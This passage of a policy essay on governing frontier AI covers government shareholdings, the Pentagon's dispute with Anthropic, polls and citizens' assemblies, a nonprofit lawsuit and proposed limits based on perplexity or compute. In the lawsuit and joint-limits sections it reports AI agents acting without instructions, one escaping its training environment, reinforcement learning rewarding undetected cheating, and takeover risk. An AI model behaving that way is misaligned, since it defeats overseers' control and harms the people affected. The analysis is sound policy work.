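NASA's history supports giving that team its own money. While the shuttle Columbia was in orbit in 2003, managers turned down engineers' requests for photographs of a wing that debris had struck at launch. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven people. The official investigators recommended an independent engineering authority with separate funding and no responsibility for the schedule or costs.

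The monitors also need someone with power to act on what they find. The US Energy Department owns the sites that make nuclear weapons and largely regulates safety there. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has its own experts and can make public recommendations, but the energy secretary can reject those recommendations. A similar board for AGI could tell the public that a model was dangerous, or at least Congress if the details were secret, but it could not stop the model.

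### Open Global Investment

Bostrom thinks it would be better for governments to improve the present system than to replace it. Under his plan, AGI companies would list their shares and encourage foreigners to buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Shares with extra votes could be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special taxes on them, but it could still block a product or halt development for safety reasons.

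International share ownership needs no new treaty organisation, so it avoids most of the delay. It might also ease the race between countries. Suppose two countries in the racing model, which Bostrom helped to write, each own a fifth of the other's leading developer, and this lowers their enmity from 1 to 0.8. If nobody knows any team's capability and μ is 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 38%. But dividends would do little to reassure a government that feared a rival's weapons, and Bostrom accepts that shares alone would not persuade America's rivals to give up their own projects today.

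Anthropic's stock market listing moved it towards his model. Anyone with a brokerage account can now own part of the company, but the founders and the trust still control it. Wider ownership would not by itself make directors more careful, because under the Meta ruling their duties do not extend to stockholders' other interests.

Bostrom wants political and business leaders to own shares so that they will resist confiscation. A more serious problem is that those leaders would also lose money whenever a regulator halted a model. The kill switches abroad that he suggests to protect foreign investors could also be used to punish a government for regulating too strictly. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by guaranteeing compensation if the state seizes a company but none if it delays a model for safety reasons. Officials who decide on halts should not own shares.

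Open Global Investment does not settle how many companies there should be. Several companies would continue to race each other. Having only one would mean the government helping it buy its competitors or keep them out, which would leave the public facing a for-profit monopoly.

### The US government as part-owner

The American government already owns parts of many companies. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* explains that its earlier stakes mostly came from temporary bailouts. Under President Trump, it has taken shares in more than a dozen companies, according to American Action Forum. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* reports that these stakes include 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and 15% of the rare-earth producer MP Materials, which made the Defense Department MP Materials' largest shareholder.

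In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the US government 5% of the company, a stake worth about $42.6 billion according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026). OpenAI presented it as a way for the public to share in AI's profits, and wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The talks were very preliminary, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

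The offer emerged while the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, and Tom's Hardware noted that it came days after Washington had delayed GPT-5.6. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that a regulator may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower the value of a company the government partly owns, and that officials may favour that company when they award contracts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby argues that investors would see the stake as a sign that such contracts were coming.

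The size of the government's financial interest would probably matter less than which companies it covered. A 5% owner would gain about $450 million on average from the risky release in the earlier example, far less than society's expected loss of $20 billion. The Treasury already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, which gives it a bigger interest in their success than 5% of the shares would, but that tax applies to every company. A stake in OpenAI alone would give officials a reason to approve its models and delay Anthropic's. Equal stakes in all the large developers would remove most of the reason to favour one over another, though start-ups might still be at a disadvantage.

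Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger transfer in June. The Next Web reports that his bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, and that the government would use its votes to get board seats. His office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, responded to such ideas by warning against nationalisation.

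Half of the votes would let public representatives press for a delay from inside the boardroom, which 5% would not. The financial conflict would also grow. The Sanders fund would be worth about $20,000 per American, so a halt that lowered the share price by 2% would cost each person about $400 on paper, compared with about $2.50 under OpenAI's proposal. Voters who relied on the fund's annual dividend might punish a politician who supported the halt.

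### The Defense Department and Anthropic

A government can come into conflict with an AI developer whose products it buys, even if it owns no shares in the company. The Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

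Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this timeline from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a clause. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

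The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds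 Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the government (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

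The department has a democratic argument, since voters elect the government that commands the armed forces and nobody outside Anthropic elected the people who wrote its terms. A company that decides which lawful military operations may use its product has a kind of public power, and critics of private control over releases object to the same thing. But suppliers can normally decline a sale, and the Cato Institute points out that the government could have cancelled the contract and chosen another vendor. Congress could settle the underlying question by passing a law on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, which would bind both the department and every supplier.

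The blacklisting went further than ending a contract because it also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Other developers may conclude that they will lose business if they restrict the government's use of their models. If the same administration can also delay their releases, they have even more reason to drop a restriction it dislikes. The dispute shows that officials can put heavy pressure on a company for being more cautious than they want, but it does not show that they would approve a dangerous model, because it was about permitted uses.

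### Can a government oversee a developer it owns or needs?

Governments tend to enforce rules less strictly against public bodies than private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned power plants and hospitals were about 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, and about 20% less likely to be fined. Fining a public hospital takes money from patients or taxpayers, and the hospital's managers may have political allies. An AGI project with the president's support would be even harder to punish.

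Norway manages a similar conflict better. The state owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, but a separate agency regulates offshore safety. In 2010, after a well at the Gullfaks C platform came close to a blowout, the regulator ordered the company, then called Statoil, to review how it planned its wells. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, Norway's regulator did not also have to promote the industry. If the US government took shares in AI companies, it could likewise put them in a fund whose managers had no contact with the officials who review models.

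A government's dependence on an AI model is harder to fix than the model's ownership. If the armed forces planned every operation with one company's model, a regulator who halted it would weaken the country's defences, and few officials would do that over a risk they could not prove. The Defense Department allowed itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, but a regulator might need to stop a dangerous model within hours. The government should therefore keep a tested replacement from a different developer for any model its essential services rely on.

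## How the public itself can influence AI development

Regulators, trustees and government shareholders act on the public's behalf. People can also try to influence AI developers directly, by answering pollsters, deliberating in organised groups, voting or going to court. Of these, only votes and lawsuits can legally force anyone to act, and they don't always do so.

| Channel | What the public supplies | Who has to respond | Is anyone bound? |
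|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Answers to a pollster's questions, or signatures | Nobody | No |
| Deliberation | Recommendations from a group that has studied the issue | Whoever set up the group, if they promised to | Rarely |
| Voting | Votes for candidates or on a ballot measure | The winners, or the officials who carry out the measure | Yes for most ballot measures, no for candidates' promises |
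| Litigation | A legal claim with evidence | The defendants and the judge | Yes, if the court issues an order |

### What the polls found

Americans of both parties want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans held that view in a September survey by the polling centre AP-NORC. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports deeper worries from the same month. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked people for several years how excited or concerned they are about AI.

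| Poll in 2026 | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September, 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September, national poll of adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
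| Pew, June, 3,488 adults | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys, including Pew's, to see how much the wording matters. He used only surveys that recruited people at random, because opt-in online panels, which anyone can join, can give badly biased results. All five found more negative views than positive ones. The wording mainly changed how many people took a middle position.

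The wording matters more when pollsters ask what to do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, Common Dreams reported that more than two thirds of likely voters backed a proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses people) and pause advanced AI until a new regulator has set safety rules. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% preferred to slow down. These results are compatible because some people who would choose a slowdown will probably also accept a pause if a pollster offers it alone and describes it as temporary.

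Opinion is more favourable in some other regions. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* draws on a 2026 survey of 32 countries. Most Americans called AI's current effect on society mixed, but 35% called it negative and only 10% positive. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern in Gallup's data, where people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be the most fearful. An American majority for slowing down therefore can't represent everyone the technology affects.

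### What polls leave out

People's support for something often falls when they learn what it costs. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

Polls about AI safety seldom specify what people would give up for it. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but the question left out how long the delay would be and what people would lose. Waiting a month for a better chatbot is different from waiting five years for a cancer drug. Pollsters could ask people to choose between policies with different risks and delays, so the problem is partly with the questions rather than with polling itself.

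Polls also give little indication of how strongly people feel. Someone who is "somewhat concerned" about human survival may think the danger very unlikely. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters surveyed in May and June 2026 said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all those surveyed listed AI among their two most important issues. Politicians can safely ignore even a large majority's concern about AI if those people vote on other issues.

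*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) found that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but that there was little agreement on who should regulate it.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly gives a small group of people time and information that a poll cannot provide. The organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses. If 5% of recipients volunteer, 20,000 invitations produce 1,000 volunteers. A computer then draws perhaps 100 of them at random, within quotas for age, sex, region and education, so that the group resembles the population. Organisers usually pay the members, because otherwise only people with money and spare time could take part.

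The assembly's members meet over several weekends. They question experts and campaigners who disagree with each other, discuss the evidence in small groups with a neutral facilitator, and then draft and vote on recommendations. The government or other body that set up the assembly receives the recommendations and responds to them if it has promised to.

The reason to hold an assembly is to learn what ordinary people conclude after they have studied a proposal's drawbacks. It is a poor way to measure public opinion. If 64 of 100 members support a proposal, another random hundred could easily have produced any number from about 55 to 73. People who agree to give up several weekends may also differ from those who decline the invitation.

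Those conclusions can differ a lot from participants' first answers. Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls, a shorter format in which randomly chosen customers meet for a weekend. The share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. The companies invested in wind power, and in 1999 the state passed a law requiring more of it.

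A citizens' assembly's influence depends on what politicians have agreed to do afterwards. In Ireland, 99 citizens considered the constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion for any reason. The government called a referendum, and in 2018 two thirds of voters chose to repeal the ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate assembly "without filter", but the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of them. The assembly's members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

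Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI in early 2024. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote nonbinding recommendations for European AI policy.

### The companies' experiments in 2023

AI companies tried their own forms of public input in 2023. Anthropic's experiment is the most useful to study because it changed a product, though only slightly.

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

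The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements. The software had sorted participants into two groups that tended to vote differently, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported. This excluded divisive statements, such as one that AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. About half of the ideas in the resulting public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own.

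Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories. So the participants' lack of expertise did no measurable harm to the model.

In March 2024, Anthropic added only one principle from the public's list in the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The principle is that the model should be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document, which its staff wrote with advice from outside experts.

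OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test ways of collecting public views on how its models should behave. In 2025, it surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries and revised some of its rules where respondents disagreed with them. Meta and Stanford University brought together about 1,500 people from four countries to discuss chatbots.

All these exercises were about how a chatbot should talk to people. None of the companies asked the public whether to train a more powerful model, how much risk to accept in a release, or when to stop. The companies also chose the questions and decided which answers to use.

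### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks.

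The second condition gives the public a kind of veto. Even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, companies would still have to persuade the public to want it. This makes sense because a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still put most people out of work or give its owner enormous power.

At present the public would probably refuse. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey released that month, nearly three quarters of American adults favoured slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had shown it was safe. The institute was campaigning for the ban, but pollsters with no position on it have found similar results.

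The statement does not define strong buy-in, and the definition could decide the outcome. A poll would be the cheapest test, but companies could advertise until a majority agreed and then start building before people changed their minds. Someone would also have to decide which countries count. A better test would have an assembly work out the conditions under which people would accept superintelligence, and then have national legislatures vote to make those conditions binding. The signatories could reasonably answer that the details can wait, since neither of the statement's two conditions is close to being met.

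### Votes on data centres

In November 2026, many Americans voted directly on data centres, which AI companies need. CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states, most of them on whether or how to restrict construction. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them, and the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, which fits earlier polling. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 65% of adults in Quinnipiac's March survey opposed an AI data centre in their community, and electricity costs were the most common reason.

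A ballot measure with legal force binds a town, unlike a poll or an assembly. But it doesn't control what a company trains or releases, and a developer that loses a vote in one town can build its data center in another. If enough towns refuse data centers, computing power will become more expensive and AI development may slow a little for careful and careless companies alike, even though no one asked the voters about AI safety.

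Congressional elections can lead to safety rules, but voters must choose between candidates on a whole set of policies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails for AI. That preference may not change many votes, because few people rank AI among their main concerns. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well.

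Californians can act more directly by passing a state law by ballot. To put a measure to voters, its sponsors need signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Most of the leading American developers are based in the state, so voters there could require outside approval before a release. Companies would campaign against such a measure. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on a successful Californian measure that exempted them from treating drivers as employees.

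### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop the development of the most advanced AI models. Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026).

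The nonprofits' case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Plaintiffs can use it to enforce other laws, and a judge can order a company to stop a practice but can't award damages. The nonprofits accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) explains that they want the court to declare certain practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI itself.

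The best evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the defendants. The complaint quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also lists incidents in which AI agents acted without instructions, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Together, this evidence makes it hard for the companies to deny that the danger is real.

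They have several other defences. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. In 2023, California's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations by ruling that staff time diverted to countering a practice can count as such a loss. The nonprofits would still have to prove that they spent this time for reasons other than the lawsuit.

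Proving the harm will be harder. Past break-ins might justify an order to secure test environments, but the plaintiffs want the court to stop development because of what future models might do. An executive's general warning does not prove that any particular model will cause a disaster.

The companies can also argue that the decision belongs to legislators, since California regulated frontier AI in SB 53 and chose not to ban it. This argument would not necessarily end the case, because under California law a legislature's failure to prohibit something does not by itself make it fair. But judges are often reluctant to set economic policy, and an order here would require one judge to define frontier AI and supervise five of the world's largest technology businesses.

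When Bot Mutiny reported on the case on November 13, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so the first important ruling is unlikely before 2027.

A complete halt looks unlikely, but if the case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Elon Musk lost his lawsuit, but without the testimony that the chair of OpenAI's safety committee gave in it, the public would not have learned that the committee had asked for two delays.

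State attorneys general have a better chance in court because they usually don't have to show that they lost money themselves. Claims Journal reports that in September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. In October eight other states sued OpenAI over harm to users. They want an order barring self-improving models unless the company can ensure the models follow human values. A judge could grant either request more easily than a freeze on the whole industry because each is narrower.

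### Does the public know enough?

Few people can interpret a model's test results or judge whether its safeguards will hold, which is a good reason not to put individual releases to a popular vote. An uninformed majority could block a safe and useful model, or approve a dangerous one because it was free.

Much of the disagreement about AI, however, is about value judgments rather than technical questions. Experts can estimate the chance that a release causes a disaster, but their training doesn't qualify them to decide what chance other people should have to accept in return for the benefits. Experts also disagree with each other. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee to reduce the risk from inside, while Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave such companies. Juries decide cases after hearing experts contradict each other, and an assembly could likewise decide questions such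 as how much risk a release may carry.

The public does not seem to want to make technical decisions. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, the top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies.

A more serious objection is that consultation can make a decision look democratic when it isn't. Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, made this argument about city planning in 1969. She ranked forms of participation on a ladder and classed consultation as "tokenism" when officials remain free to ignore what they hear. The consultations that companies ran in 2023 fit her description fairly well. They did no obvious harm, but a company could cite its thousand participants when critics ask who gave it permission to build AGI, even though it never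 asked the participants whether it should.

The remedy is to settle the assembly's powers before it meets. An independent body should choose the members and witnesses, and whoever receives the recommendations should have a fixed deadline to accept each one or publish a reason for refusing it. The OpenAI Foundation could arrange this without a new law, since its safety committee can already halt a release. The Foundation could ask an assembly to set the highest acceptable risk for a launch, and require the committee to explain publicly any decision to exceed that limit.

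## Agreements on limits among companies and among governments

If OpenAI accepted a strict limit on risk, whether a citizens' assembly or its own directors chose it, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers could carry on as before. OpenAI would probably have fewer accidents, which would be of some benefit after the Hugging Face break-in. But its customers could switch to a rival's newer model, and everyone would still face the risk from that model.

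OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from an isolated training environment, and says it did so "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want governments or rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

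### How a joint limit changes the choice

In the earlier example, a company gains $10 billion by launching a month early. Suppose it has one competitor, each company is worth $1 trillion, and the $10 billion comes from the slower company's customers. If each early launch carries a 0.1% chance of an accident that ruins both companies, that risk costs each company $1 billion on average per early launch.

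| | Company B waits | Company B launches early |
|---|---|---|
| Company A waits | Neither gains or loses | A loses $11 billion, B gains $9 billion |
| Company A launches early | A gains $9 billion, B loses $11 billion | Each loses $2 billion |

Company A ends up $9 billion better off by launching early, whatever Company B does. Company B faces the same choice, so both launch early, and each ends up $2 billion worse off than if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI developers in July.

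An agreement to wait changes a company's choice only if breaking it costs the company more than $9 billion. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed $18 billion. The other company could also retaliate by abandoning the agreement. The company that cheated would then gain $9 billion once and lose $2 billion in every later round, so cheating would be unprofitable only if it expected at least five more rounds. The threat of retaliation would not deter a company that expected to win outright with one early launch, as in the racing model.

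An agreement on limits needs a quantity to measure, a threshold, a way to verify compliance and a consequence for breaking it. In a fishing agreement, for example, governments count the tonnes of cod caught, set a quota, send inspectors to the ports and take away the licences of boats that exceed the quota. Without inspectors, honest crews would soon suspect that they were the only ones obeying it.

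An agreement with all four parts can provide collective security, which protects each party only if the others also comply. Some developers already make their restraint conditional on that of others. Lawfare quotes a leading developer that expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, so they want a limit that rises over time instead of a halt. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend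 on whether people can still monitor what models do.

They added that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should make the same commitment.

The proposal specifies what to measure, but Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Until somebody settles these three parts, no developer has to do anything differently. Still, it would be unfair to expect every detail in an opening offer, and a company that dictated them all would seem to be writing rules for its rivals.

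### Perplexity as a yardstick

The quantity is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large amount of text.

Suppose a test sentence has three words left, and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the model's typical probability for a correct word. Perplexity is the inverse, which is 4. The model is as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely words each time. A better model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, known as log-perplexity or loss, which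 is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own figures on November 22. OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). The log-perplexities below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the middle columns follow from the definition.

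| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | "Further transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects |

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw on what a model has already learned by predicting text, so progress in prediction is the best single guide to progress in AI. This measure keeps working after models have mastered a benchmark, and it captures gains from better methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures would show competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to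 justify revealing this.

He also noted that scores are hard to compare across companies, partly because their models split text into tokens differently. He added that nobody knows how low perplexity can go, and that a score does not show which dangerous things a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A threshold of 0.70 would therefore be partly a guess.

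### Objections to a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the time to find better ways to train models.

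There is good evidence that models with similar loss can differ a lot in capability. Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. If developers had frozen perplexity at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have built something close to GPT-5.2.

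*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how a company could cheat on a limit on perplexity. It could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give a probability of zero to every word containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but might not notice that a company had changed how it splits text into tokens or had chosen data that worsened the score. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

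More reinforcement learning would bring other safety problems, because it strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, including cheating that the scorer fails to notice. It would also let models keep improving. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a year's progress would take at most about 23 months under a limit. Ivanov doubts that the result would apply directly to them, since companies facing a limit would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

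Any better pretraining methods that companies found during a limit would build up unused. Larsen and colleagues call this stock an overhang. If the limit ended or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump within months.

These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but weaker reasons to reject it. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would provide more time and developers could add further limits later.

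### Other things to limit

One alternative is to limit how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their computers and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses the rest mostly to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast AI self-improvement, by a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so governments would have to use the year to agree on something more durable.

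According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. That wait is short compared with the eleven weeks METR took to assess Anthropic's research.

| What to limit | Main way around it | What a checker needs |
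|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | More reinforcement learning | Unreleased models, training data and a shared test text |
| Computing power in one training run | More efficient methods | Records of what the chips did |
| Share of computing power spent on capabilities | Describing the research as something else | Audited accounts of all computer use |
| Waiting time before internal use | Using an unfinished version during the wait | Logs of who used the model and when |

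### Who would set and enforce the limits?

Each company knows where it stands on every measure and will prefer a limit that restricts its rivals first. A perplexity limit, for example, would most restrict a company that leads in pretraining but might barely affect one that leads in reinforcement learning. An outside body should therefore choose the measure and the threshold, even if the companies supply most of the data.

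Pachocki seems to accept that companies can't police themselves indefinitely. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that in a September essay Pachocki asked for voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Fortune (2026) reports that he and Amodei both signed the employees' July letter asking for the US government's help.

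The government's main response so far is much weaker. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Altman has said that a discussion of perplexity could further the accord's goals, since the signatories promised to establish safety standards. That would let the companies talk to each other, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to punish a breach.

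In the example above, the penalty has to exceed $9 billion to deter a breach, and no American AI law provides for anything close to that. A regulator that could suspend a model would be more likely to deter one, because it could take away the gain.

### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals who agree to hold back better products limit what customers can buy, much as a cartel does. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The court held that competitors can't justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

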